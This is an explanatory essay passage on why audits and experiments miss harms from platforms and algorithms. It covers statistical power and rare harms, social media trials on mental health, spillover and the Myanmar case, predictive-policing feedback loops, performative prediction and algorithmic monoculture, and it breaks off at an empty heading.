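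Small studies can also overstate effects. With 250 people per group, a difference has to reach about 0.18 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect is a benefit of 0.06, any study that finds a significant benefit will overstate it at least about threefold. If journals publish significant results more often, the published average will also be too high.

### Harms too rare to show up

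Researchers study rare harms by counting cases instead of comparing average scores. If a harm affects a fraction p of users, the chance of seeing no cases among n users is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A study that finds no cases among 3,000 users can therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 1 in 1,000. The true rate could still be 1 in 100,000, which would mean 10,000 people harmed among a billion users.

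A big platform could probably study 300,000 users, and finding no cases among them would rule out rates above 1 in 100,000. But depression, eating disorders and suicide all occur without social media, so researchers have to detect a rise above a background rate. Suppose 10 people in 100,000 suffer some severe harm each year without the platform, and the platform adds one more. For a yes-or-no outcome this rare, σ² is roughly equal to the rate, and the power formula gives a sample of about 17 million people per group, so only a very large platform could run the experiment.

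Individual reports can reveal rare harms when the cause is obvious. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) states that Snapchat was receiving 10,000 reports of sextortion, or blackmail with sexual images, each month in 2022. A victim can usually tell who is blackmailing her and which app he used, so nobody needs a comparison group to establish what happened. Reports are much less informative about a teenager who becomes depressed over two years, because neither she nor her doctor can tell whether she would have become depressed anyway.

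### Averages that hide a harmed minority

Even a study with enough people can miss serious harm if it looks only at the average. Suppose 1,000 teenagers, whose scores on a wellbeing scale have a standard deviation of 10 points, start using an app. The app lowers the scores of 100 of them by 9 points and raises the scores of the other 900 by 1 point. The losses and gains both total 900 points, so the average effect is zero. A perfect experiment with a million such users would also find an average effect of about zero. If the app's effects were unrelated to people's starting scores, the only trace would be a wider spread of scores among users, with a standard deviation of about 10.4 points instead of 10.

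If researchers knew in advance which teenagers were vulnerable, then by the formula they would need only 20 people per group to detect a 9-point drop, which is 0.9 standard deviations. Usually they don't know, so they test subgroups such as girls, boys, younger users, heavy users and anxious users. If the app has no effect, each comparison has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and 20 independent comparisons have a 64 percent chance of at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰).

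A stricter threshold solves this problem. If each of the 20 comparisons has to pass at 0.25 percent instead of 5 percent, the overall chance of a false alarm falls back to about 5 percent, but each subgroup needs nearly twice as many people. Naming one or two subgroups before seeing the data requires fewer people, but it works only if the researchers guess correctly.

### Teenagers and social media

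These problems complicate the argument over whether social media damages teenagers' mental health. Felton (2026) recounts in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* that self-harm, suicide and reported depression have risen among American teenagers since about 2012. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zachary Rausch think social media was a substantial cause. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson disagrees, writing in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health* (2026) that time on social media has "basically zero" value for predicting young people's mental health once researchers control for things like personality and family environment.

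Most of the evidence comes from surveys that compare heavy and light users. Haidt and Rausch emphasize an analysis of 10,904 British 14-year-olds. Those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet criteria for depression as those who spent less than one hour. Among girls the ratio was 2.65, similar to the 2.45 for girls who slept less than seven hours a night.

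Skeptics more often cite correlations, which run from −1 to 1. Jeff Hancock, a psychologist at Stanford, and his colleagues pooled 226 studies in 2022 and found a correlation of 0.01 between social media use and overall wellbeing. Haidt and Rausch object that this measure mixed depression and anxiety with other outcomes, such as social wellbeing. Hancock's team also reported separate correlations of 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety. The objection is fair, because averaging across outcomes can hide harm, as averaging across people can.

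A correlation of 0.13, which many researchers would call small, can describe the same data as a doubled risk. At that correlation, social media use would account for only 1.7 percent of the variation in depression (0.13 squared). But if 10 percent of teenagers are depressed, and both hours of use and symptoms follow a bell curve, about 13 percent of the heaviest-using fifth would be depressed, nearly double the 7 percent of the lightest-using fifth.

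Neither number shows that social media causes depression. Depressed teenagers may spend more time on their phones, and trouble at home could lead to both. Studies that follow the same people for years can help to show which came first, but their results conflict:

- A Swedish study followed more than 3,000 young people for five years. After adjusting for how the participants already differed at the start, the researchers could not predict later mental health from hours of use, according to Pedro (2026), in *Social media and young people’s mental health*.
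- In a five-year study of more than 11,000 American adolescents, addiction-like use and depressive symptoms seemed to reinforce each other in mid-adolescence, particularly among girls. Anxiety showed no such cycle, as Dolan (2026), in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, reports.
- Haidt and Rausch cite a study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 in which heavy use predicted later symptoms of the depression and anxiety type.
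- Ferguson and three colleagues pooled 46 studies and found no clinically relevant link with time spent, according to Simply Psychology's *Time Spent on Social Media & Adolescent Mental Health Problems*.

The findings may conflict partly because the Swedish study measured time spent, while the American study measured compulsive use. A teenager who can't stop scrolling may already be in some distress, so compulsive use would probably correlate with depression more strongly than time spent does, whatever effect the platform itself has.

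### Experiments in which people stop using a platform

Random assignment avoids the problem of reverse causation. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), the largest such experiment, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. All were adults who used the platform for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers, some of whom worked at Meta, offered a random 27 percent of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and everyone else $25 to stay off for only the first week. Since both groups quit for a while, the six-week group had less reason to report feeling better just because they thought they should.

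Afterwards, participants said how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the previous four weeks. On an index of all three, quitting Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, and quitting Instagram by 0.041. The average change on a single question was equivalent to about 4 percent of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

Earlier experiments were too small to detect effects of this size reliably. By the power formula, detecting an effect of 0.06 takes about 4,400 people per group, but the seven earlier experiments that Allcott and colleagues considered comparable each had between 130 and 1,955 people across all groups. Their estimates ranged from 0.02 to 0.47, with a weighted average of 0.11, and the highest came from a study of 140 people. Even the new Instagram experiment was somewhat small. An effect of 0.041 requires about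 9,500 people per group, and only about 3,600 people in the six-week group finished the final survey. Adjusting for their starting mood recovered some precision.

The Instagram result also shows how testing many outcomes at once makes it harder to establish an effect on any one of them. Taken alone, the result was significant, with a p-value (the chance that luck alone would produce a difference at least that large) of 0.016. But the researchers had measured 61 outcomes, most of them political, and adjusting for that raised the figure to 0.14, which was not significant by the standard they had set in advance.

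The effect of quitting Instagram was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice the estimate for any other group. Allcott and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the evidence that the four age-and-sex groups differed was borderline (p = 0.062). However, people had worried about Instagram's effect on young women for years, so the subgroup was hardly arbitrary. The result is a good reason to run a large trial on young women, but it does not yet establish that the effect is larger for them.

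The experiment also measured less than the full effect of social media. Phone-tracking data showed that people who quit Instagram spent the freed time on other apps. If those apps lower people's mood in similar ways, the combined harm could be larger than 0.041. However, fewer than 1 percent of the people invited completed the experiment, and those who did may have differed from other users in unrecorded ways.

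Experiments that limit social media use are much harder to learn from when participants don't cut back. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* describes four experiments that tried to replicate an influential 2018 study, in which students limited Facebook, Snapchat and Instagram to 10 minutes a day each. In the first three, researchers generally asked iPhone users under 30 to keep to 30 minutes of social media a day for three weeks. Of the 346 people with a limit who supplied later data, only 10 percent kept to it in even one week. In the fourth, the researchers allowed 60 minutes and sent daily reminders, but more than half of those with the limit didn't meet it on any of the 21 days. The limits produced no meaningful improvement in wellbeing.

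That is good evidence that asking young adults to use social media less doesn't work, but weak evidence about what would happen if they did use it less. Suppose one person in ten kept to the limit and gained 0.2 standard deviations, while nobody else changed. The group's average would rise by 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting that would take 40,000 people per group, and the four experiments had 873 participants in total.

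Some studies report much larger benefits. *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues, 2025) found that symptoms of depression fell by 24.8 percent among young adults during a one-week break from social media. But this was a cohort study, not a randomized trial, so some of the drop may reflect people's expectations or ordinary recovery. In 2020, Meta ran a randomized test, Project Mercury, in which some users left Facebook for a week. According to the company's own summary, they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Haidt and Rausch report that Meta then called off further work, and that the results became public only through a lawsuit.

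### Pooling the trials

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies to get a more precise estimate. Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found that using social media less had an average benefit of 0.088 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval that included zero. Three other papers found larger benefits: *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025), *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025), and *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*. The table gives the benefits in standard deviations.

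| Meta-analysis | Studies | Depression | Anxiety | Wellbeing or mixed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferguson | 27 | – | – | 0.09 |
| Burnell and colleagues | 32 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| May and colleagues | 10 | 0.25 | – | – |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | 35 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

Much of the disagreement is about which trials to pool. In *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, Thrul, Devkota and colleagues re-analyzed Ferguson's studies by the length of the break. Breaks of less than a week made people feel worse by 0.175 standard deviations, while longer breaks made them feel better by 0.156. Withdrawal would explain that pattern. The 35-study analysis also found larger effects on depression in longer trials. But a team led by Laura Lemahieu, a communication researcher at the University of Antwerp, pooled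 trials in which adults gave up social media completely and found no improvement, according to PsyPost.

The three teams must have pooled many of the same trials, so their positive results do not independently confirm one another. Those trials were also mostly small. The 35 studies had 7,160 participants in total, less than a quarter of the 31,282 who finished the experiments by Allcott and colleagues. In those experiments, quitting Facebook improved depression by only 0.039 standard deviations, and quitting Instagram improved it by 0.026. Small studies tend to exaggerate effects, which probably explains part of the gap. It may not explain all of it, since May and colleagues still found an effect of 0.25 after adjusting for publication bias, and some of the small trials restricted several platforms at once. A break of several weeks seems to help adults slightly on average, and the true effect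 is probably closer to the estimates from Allcott and colleagues than to 0.2.

The trials provide much less evidence about teenagers. The average age in the studies that Burnell and colleagues pooled was 23, and every sample consisted of college students or other adults. *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health, sleep, physical activity*, the plan for a new trial with groups of young friends, notes that relatively few trials have included anyone under 18.

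### How small is too small to matter

Better data could settle some of these disagreements. A large trial with 14-year-olds would show whether they react more strongly than adults, and one designed around young women could test the Instagram result. But researchers who agreed on every number could still disagree about whether the effect was large enough to act on.

Haidt and Rausch show how a small average effect could matter a great deal across a population. Their example uses a common wellbeing scale with a mean of 51 and a standard deviation of 7. A score below 41 suggests probable depression, and about 7.7 percent of people score that low. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 standard deviations, that share would fall by about a third, to 5 percent.

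Replacing 0.22 with the 0.041 and 0.060 from the largest experiment gives a drop of only 7 to 11 percent. Haidt and Rausch estimate that 39 million American teenagers use social media. Among them, that drop would still mean roughly 220,000 to 320,000 fewer below the line. The calculation is speculative, because it applies results from adults to teenagers and assumes everyone's score moves by the same amount. If a vulnerable minority suffers most of the harm, the true number could be much higher or lower.

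Allcott and colleagues describe their effects as smaller than other benchmarks. The average psychological intervention, such as cognitive behavioral therapy or mindfulness training, improves wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations, and young American adults' scores on a distress scale worsened by 0.37 between 2008 and 2022. A benefit of 0.041 standard deviations might still matter to a health ministry responsible for millions of teenagers, even if one person could reasonably ignore it when deciding whether to delete Instagram.

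The two sides also disagree about which mistake would be worse. Haidt and Rausch want readers to apply the standard of a civil trial, where the side more likely to be right wins. They argue that making children wait until 16 for an account, as Australia now does, would do little harm if social media turned out to be safe, while wrongly declaring it safe would harm millions. Their critics think a ban would do more harm than that. Ferguson warns of government intrusion into online speech. Teenagers also report benefits from social media. In a Pew survey that Haidt and Rausch cite, 74 percent said it made them feel more connected to what was happening in their friends' lives.

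Felton argues that the trials measure the wrong thing, and takes no side on whether the measured effects are small. Haidt's theory is about teenagers who join social media and stay for years, along with nearly everyone they know, but the typical trial asks an adult to leave for a few weeks while everyone else stays. Some effects may persist after a person quits, and others may reach her through her friends. A girl who deletes Instagram still eats lunch with people who are scrolling through it, and she may miss the party they arranged there. Comparing her with the friends who stayed can't show how she would have felt if none of them had ever joined.

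## Effects on communities and feedback loops

A harmful system can pass a well-run test because of spillover, statisticians' term for an effect of one person's exposure on other people, including those in a comparison group. It can also pass because of a feedback loop, in which the system's outputs change the records that people would use to check it.

### The part of the effect that everyone shares

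Suppose a platform makes people more hostile toward a minority, and a survey scores hostility from 0 to 100. Let each person's score be

a + b·(own exposure) + c·(share of the community exposed).

Here a is the score without the platform, b is the effect of using the platform oneself, and c is the effect of living among its users, who repeat what they read there. Own exposure is 1 for users and 0 for everyone else.

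Suppose a person's score on some outcome is a, plus b if they use a platform, plus c times the share of their town that uses it. Let b = 0.1 and c = 2, and suppose 80 percent of the town uses the platform. Users average a + 0.1 + 1.6, and non-users average a + 1.6. An experiment that compares the two groups would measure an effect of 0.1 whatever the share of users, because the term with c raises both averages equally. But a town where everyone used the platform would average 2.1 points higher than the same town without it, so the experiment measures less than 5 percent of the full effect.

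Spillover can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose a tool improves job applications so much that its users are 5 percentage points more likely to get an interview, but employers have a fixed number of interviews to offer. An experiment would find a benefit of 5 points, but giving the tool to everyone would help nobody, because the added competition would lower each applicant's chances by 5 points.

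### Randomizing whole communities

Researchers can measure b + c by assigning whole schools, villages or towns to have the platform or go without it. Those with the platform average a + b + c and the others average a, so the difference, b + c, is 2.1.

Randomizing whole towns instead of individuals takes far more people, because residents of a town share a local economy and local news, and their scores tend to move together. If ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between towns, and researchers survey m people in each town, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. That factor is about 101 when m is 10,000 and ρ is only 0.01. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations then takes about 160,000 people per group, or 16 towns, compared with 1,600 people per group when researchers randomize individuals. Detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations takes about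 400 towns per group. Surveying more people in each town hardly helps, because a town never provides more information than 1/ρ, or 100, unrelated people would.

The towns also have to be separate, and on a global platform they aren't. Suppose researchers give half the towns in a country a new feed, and 40 percent of the people who influence a typical resident live elsewhere, spread evenly over all the towns. In a town with the new feed, 80 percent of the people who influence a resident have it (the 60 percent who are local, plus half of the rest). In the other towns, 20 percent do. The difference is 60 percentage points, so the experiment estimates b + 0.6c, which is 1.3 instead of 2.1. It would miss more of an effect that works through national politicians or celebrities, since every town sees the same ones. Countries with their own languages are better separated, but there are few of them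 and they differ in many other ways.

Facebook opened to one college after another from 2004, which gave researchers an unusually good way to study its effects on whole communities. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with that at colleges that did not have it yet. In 2022 they reported that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, an estimate that includes effects on students whose friends joined. But Facebook did not randomize the order in which colleges joined, and it had no algorithmic feed for most of that period.

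Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, describes a move by the Australian government to make chronological feeds the default, which may soon give other countries a nationwide trial to watch. Unlike an experiment on individuals, it would change the feeds of friends and neighbors together. But it would cover only one country, and its effects would be hard to separate from those of anything else that happened in Australia that year. Australians would also still see posts by people abroad who write for algorithmic feeds.

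Platforms often change everyone's feed at once, which can distort the results of even an experiment on individuals. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook made emergency changes to its feed after the 2020 election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Because of these changes, the comparison group in the election experiment by Guess and colleagues was not using the ordinary algorithm throughout, and the experiment did not account for this.

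### What ranking teaches people to post

A ranked feed may also affect people who never see it, by changing what others write. Engagement ranking orders posts by how likely users are to click, watch, react or reply. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that people learn which kinds of posts spread under this ranking and write more of them, which gradually changes the supply of information for everyone. His article is a commentary, not a new experiment. If he is right, a user who switches to a chronological feed still reads posts written to do well in the algorithmic one, and the switch-off experiments on Facebook and X would not measure that part of the effect.

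There is fairly good evidence that ranking rewards some kinds of posts. The X experiment found that the algorithm favored political activists over news organizations. *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) reports on research that found a preference for provocative posts.

There is less evidence that people change their posts in response. The best-known example comes from internal Facebook documents that the *Wall Street Journal* published in 2021. After Facebook began giving more weight to comments and reshares in 2018, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50 to 80 percent, and blamed the algorithm change. This is one party's account of itself, and politicians have other reasons to post negative messages. On his blog *Never Met a Science*, the political scientist Kevin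 Munger goes further than Clementson and argues that audience feedback on producers is by far the largest effect of social media. But he is describing a model of the market for posts, and the feedback he has in mind would continue without the algorithm, because people also learn from likes and follower counts which posts spread.

Some evidence points the other way. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, combined two large panel surveys with records of what people did online. He found no statistically significant link between using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram and becoming worse at telling true claims from false ones. Media Bias Detector's *examining media coverage of misinformation* summarizes research by Hosseinmardi and Watts, which found that people's own choices drive most consumption of extreme content. A more recent study found that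 only 0.4 percent of algorithmic recommendations led to videos from extremist channels.

These findings count against the popular view that algorithms push unwilling users toward falsehoods. They are weaker evidence against Clementson, because Garrett measured only the effect of a person's own use. If false claims spread from feeds to television and family conversations, light users would become more misinformed along with heavy users. Still, heavy users would presumably be affected more, and Garrett found no sign of that, which makes a large effect on factual beliefs less likely. A direct test would change how a platform ranks a random set of creators and then record what they post. The platform could run this test now, but an outside auditor could not. An auditor could document that posts had become angrier over five years, but would struggle to show that ranking was the cause.

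### Facebook in Myanmar

The most serious accusation that a feed harmed a community concerns the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. From August 2017 the country's military killed thousands of them and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. In 2018 the chairman of a United Nations fact-finding mission said social media had played a "determining role". The mission reported later that year that senior generals should be investigated for genocide. It called Facebook a useful instrument for spreading hate in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet, and it judged the company's response slow and ineffective.

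The mission was more careful about cause in its written report. It called for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence, and regretted that the company could not supply data on hate speech in Myanmar. Investigators established that hatred of the Rohingya was widespread on Facebook and that the company did too little about it, but not how much of the violence would have happened anyway. Myanmar had persecuted the Rohingya for decades, and deadly riots broke out in 2012, when few people there were online. But the equation shows why no study of users could have measured the harm. A Rohingya villager who had never opened Facebook had an own exposure of 0, so the platform could affect her only through other people, and a study of users would not have included her.

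Facebook commissioned the consultancy BSR to assess its human rights impact in Myanmar and published the assessment in November 2018. The assessment concluded that the company had not done enough to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence, and Facebook agreed. In a 2021 paper for Harvard's Carr Center, Mark Latonero and Aaina Agarwal criticized the assessment as a model for judging algorithms because it came after the violence and paid little attention to the systems that ranked and recommended posts. Amnesty International addressed those systems in 2022, concluding that Meta's algorithms had substantially contributed to the atrocities. Amnesty relied on testimony and company documents, which can show what a company knew and did, but not what would have happened in Myanmar without Facebook.

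In *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems*, Rakova and Dobbe (2023) argue that audits should begin with the place where a system operates. Some harms, they argue, emerge only from the relations between a system and the community around it. They borrow methods from the environmental justice movement, such as admitting more kinds of evidence and giving residents a way to seek redress. An auditor working this way in Myanmar might well have heard about the danger from Rohingya people and been able to pass on a warning, but she would still have had no estimate of c.

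### Patrols and crime records

The comparison fails for a different reason in predictive policing. PredPol, a program that police in Los Angeles and elsewhere used to choose where to patrol, was based on mathematics from earthquake research. Each recorded crime raises the predicted risk nearby for a while, as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) relays the standard objection that seismographs record earthquakes wherever they strike, while many crimes enter the records only if an officer is there to see them.

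*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the problem as an urn of colored balls. One officer covers two districts, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each in B. Every morning someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, someone adds another ball of the same color.

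Suppose the districts have equal crime, so that a patrol has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in either. The share of red balls, which represents district A's share of patrols, eventually settles at a random value, and the starting balls determine which values are likely. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every final share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, so there is a 50 percent chance that one district ends up with more than three quarters of the patrols. If it starts with 60 red balls and 40 black, perhaps because police used to patrol A more heavily, the final share of red is usually within 10 points of 60 percent. Running the process longer never reveals that the districts have equal crime. After 1,000 more recorded crimes, the expected totals are 660 for A and 440 for B, so the gap in the records grows from 20 to 220.

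The table follows 1,000 days of patrols once the share has settled at 60 percent.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a patrol finds a crime | 10% | 10% |
| Forecast share of recorded crime | 60% | 40% |
| Days patrolled | 600 | 400 |
| Crimes recorded | 60 | 40 |
| Crimes recorded per day patrolled | 0.10 | 0.10 |

An auditor who compares the forecast with the records will find that they match exactly, because the forecast sent the officer to A on 60 percent of days and so 60 percent of the recorded crimes happened in A. People in A get one and a half times as many patrols as people in B only because of past patrols. The auditor could catch the error by computing the last row from the patrol logs, but only if officers are equally likely to notice and write up a crime in both districts.

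Even a slight difference in crime rates makes the urn model's allocation of patrols worse. Ensign and colleagues prove that if the chance of finding a crime is 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, B eventually gets all the patrols. This can take a very long time. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each color, B's expected share is only about 61 percent when the urn holds 20,000 balls, compared with a fair share of 52 percent. The loop runs much faster if the system discards old records. In a simulation based on estimated drug use in Oakland, each ball had a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day. Within 1,000 simulated days, all the patrols went to the district with more drug use, though its fair share was 56.7 percent.

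Reports from the public weaken the loop, because residents can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. When Ensign and colleagues gave reported and discovered crimes equal weight, their formula put the Oakland district's share at about 60 percent, only 3 points too high. But in their simulations, PredPol itself seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses make about 80 percent of crime reports, and police at the scene make about 6 percent. The loop is therefore likely to be much weaker for burglary than for drug offenses, which rarely have a victim who calls.

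Victims don't report crime at equal rates everywhere. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used only victims' reports. Districts where people reported less got fewer predicted hot spots than their actual crime warranted, so their residents would have been underprotected. The simulation included no feedback from patrols, and the records were wrong from the start.

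### What happened in Los Angeles and Baltimore

The main field evidence against bias in predictive policing comes from an experiment that three Los Angeles police divisions ran between 2011 and 2013. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analyzed it in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* Each day, officers received a map of 20 small areas to patrol. The areas were chosen by either the algorithm or a human analyst, decided at random, and the officers didn't know which. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analyst's. Arrests inside the marked areas were roughly twice as high on the algorithm's days, but the algorithm had also picked areas with more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher. Brantingham and Mohler had helped found PredPol, so they had a stake in the result, but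 the design was sound for the question they were testing.

The experiment was a poor test for feedback. The divisions switched between maps from day to day, so if patrols on the algorithm's days changed the crime records, both the algorithm and the analysts would have worked from the changed records afterward. The loop, like c in the equation, would have affected both sides of the comparison. The experiment also used only burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims usually report. Brantingham and colleagues write that "pessimism may be warranted" if a department uses data on arrests or on crimes that officers can choose whether to pursue.

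Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to look for the loop. They compared PredPol with ordinary hot-spot policing, in which police go where crime has recently been high. Both produced feedback. PredPol was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster. The bias didn't grow steadily, as it does in the urn, and sometimes it shrank for a while as reported crime moved around the city. It also didn't always disadvantage Black residents. When PredPol learned from all crime records, patrols drifted toward White neighborhoods in most scenarios, but when it learned only from records of aggravated assault, they drifted toward Black neighborhoods.

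Predictive policing systems don't inevitably send ever more police to Black neighborhoods, contrary to the usual claim. The simulation also suggests that the Los Angeles comparison was too lenient, because analysts who choose hot spots by hand can create a feedback loop too. But Semsar and colleagues had to treat Baltimore's recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened, so their estimates of bias leave out any bias already in the records. They also assumed that patrols don't deter crime.

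Los Angeles has since dropped PredPol after audits and public criticism questioned its transparency and effectiveness, according to the Rutgers Policy Lab (2026). Predictive policing itself has continued. A speaker at the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025) observed that the term "predictive policing" had fallen out of favor while "data-driven policing" remained popular. In Europe, Wahl (2025) reports in *Comparative Report Calls for Ban on "Predictive Policing" Systems* that the civil liberties group Statewatch found predictive systems in use in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain.

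### Predictions that make themselves true

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of such loops. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that result from using that model. Its performative risk is its average error on the data it helps to produce:

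PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ measures the error on a single case. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on those data gives back the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues show that a model can be one without being the other.

Their coin-flip example also works for loans, using unrealistically high default rates to keep the arithmetic simple. If a bank charged everyone the same interest, 60 percent of one group of borrowers would default and 40 percent of another, equally large group. The bank instead predicts default rates of 50 + t and 50 − t percent and sets interest accordingly, which changes the actual rates to 60 + 0.3t and 40 − 0.3t percent. It starts with t = 10 and predicts 60 percent for the riskier group, but 63 percent default. After retraining on that result, it uses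 t = 13, and 63.9 percent default. The process settles at t = 10/(1 − 0.3), or about 14.3, where the predicted and actual rates for the riskier group are both about 64.3 percent.

That model is stable, and an auditor who compared its predictions with the outcomes would find no error. Yet about 4 in 100 of the riskier borrowers default only because of the rate the model led the bank to charge. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, compare stable points to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces never contradict it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model can be well calibrated on the outcomes it causes and still have the highest possible performative risk.

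Minimizing performative risk wouldn't protect borrowers either. In the example, the squared error is lowest at t = 25, where the bank predicts a 75 percent default rate for the riskier group and the actual rate is 67.5 percent. Those predictions are further off, but the two groups' outcomes are now more lopsided and so easier to predict. A company can therefore reduce its errors by making people more predictable, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering, as opposed to learning.

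These two feedback loops have to be detected in different ways. In the urn model, policing distorts the record of crime but doesn't change the amount of crime, so a survey of victims could expose the error. In the bank example, higher interest rates cause additional defaults, so even a perfect record would confirm the bank's forecast. Detecting those defaults would require varying interest rates at random and measuring how defaults change, which a bank can do but an outside auditor can't.

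### Correcting for feedback

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the records of crimes that police discover, and a larger share of them in districts that police patrol more often. In the table above, the system would keep each of A's 60 records with a probability of 0.4 and each of B's 40 with a probability of 0.6. That leaves an average of 24 in each district, so the system rates the two districts as equal. In simulations of both the urn and PredPol, this brought patrols close to their fair shares.

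The correction requires the police to know how likely each district was to get a patrol, and which crimes officers discovered and which the public reported. It also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate. Suppose officers in A write up minor offenses that officers in B ignore, and so record 12 crimes per 100 patrols instead of 10. The corrected system would estimate that A has 20 percent more crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if the data don't reflect true crime rates.

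Correcting for unreported crime requires an estimate of how much goes unreported in each district, which usually means surveying victims. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) tries to do without a survey by comparing each district's records with those of otherwise similar districts. This can show an auditor where to look, but it doesn't estimate the missing crime, as the paper says. It would presumably also miss any bias that the similar districts share. *FairSense* (2025) instead simulates a system's long-run behavior before anyone uses it, and policing is one of its cases. That simulation uses an invented list of crimes because it needs a full list, including crimes nobody discovers.

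A more optimistic result comes from Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. He assumes that part of the outcome, s, doesn't depend on the model. A video's quality, for instance, affects how long people watch it wherever the platform ranks it. Let β be the strength of the feedback and δ a penalty that the company sets on large predictions. Each round of retraining then turns the current prediction f into

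(s + βf)/(1 + δ).

With a feedback strength of β = 1.5 and no penalty, predictions grow without limit. With a penalty of δ = 3, they settle at s/(1 + δ − β), or 0.4s. A company can therefore stabilize even strong feedback by setting the penalty high enough. The resulting predictions are too small, but they rank everything in the right order.

The ranking is right only if feedback is equally strong everywhere. Suppose two districts have the same signal s, but the feedback strength β is 1.5 in the first and 0.5 in the second. With δ = 3, the predictions settle at 0.40s and 0.29s, so the first district's prediction is 40 percent higher even though the signal is the same. Hardt shows how to calculate β for each district from three successive versions of the model, as long as neither s nor β changes in the meantime. An auditor would have to get all three versions from the company. Even a stable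 signal can be wrong. If police have always tended to record more offenses in one district, regardless of any software, s includes that tendency.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the prediction as one of the causes of the outcome and tries to estimate its effect, which a bank's records do not show. The method assumes that a model affects each person only through the prediction about that person. If one family's default leads to a foreclosure that lowers the value of the house next door, the neighbors may default too, and the method would not attribute their default to the bank's model.

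## Harms spread across many systems

Systems that each pass their own audits can still do harm together, either because they all fail the same people or because small disadvantages multiply from one stage to the next.

### Ten employers with the same error rate

Suppose ten employers use software to screen applicants, and each wrongly rejects 20 percent of the good ones. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. If all ten use the same system in the same way, they make the same errors, and all ten reject the same 1 in 5 good applicants.

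Suppose a million good applicants each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20 percent of them. If the employers' errors are independent, probably nobody is rejected by all ten. If every employer makes the same errors, 200,000 people are. Each employer's auditor would find a 20 percent error rate in both cases, and the ten audits together would count 2 million wrongful rejections either way. Detecting the difference requires tracking the same applicants across employers.

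*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extends the term to systems that are only similar, such as those trained on the same data. It measures the effect by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if errors were independent. The ratio is 1 for the ten independent employers and about 2 million for the ten that share a system.

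### How much real systems overlap

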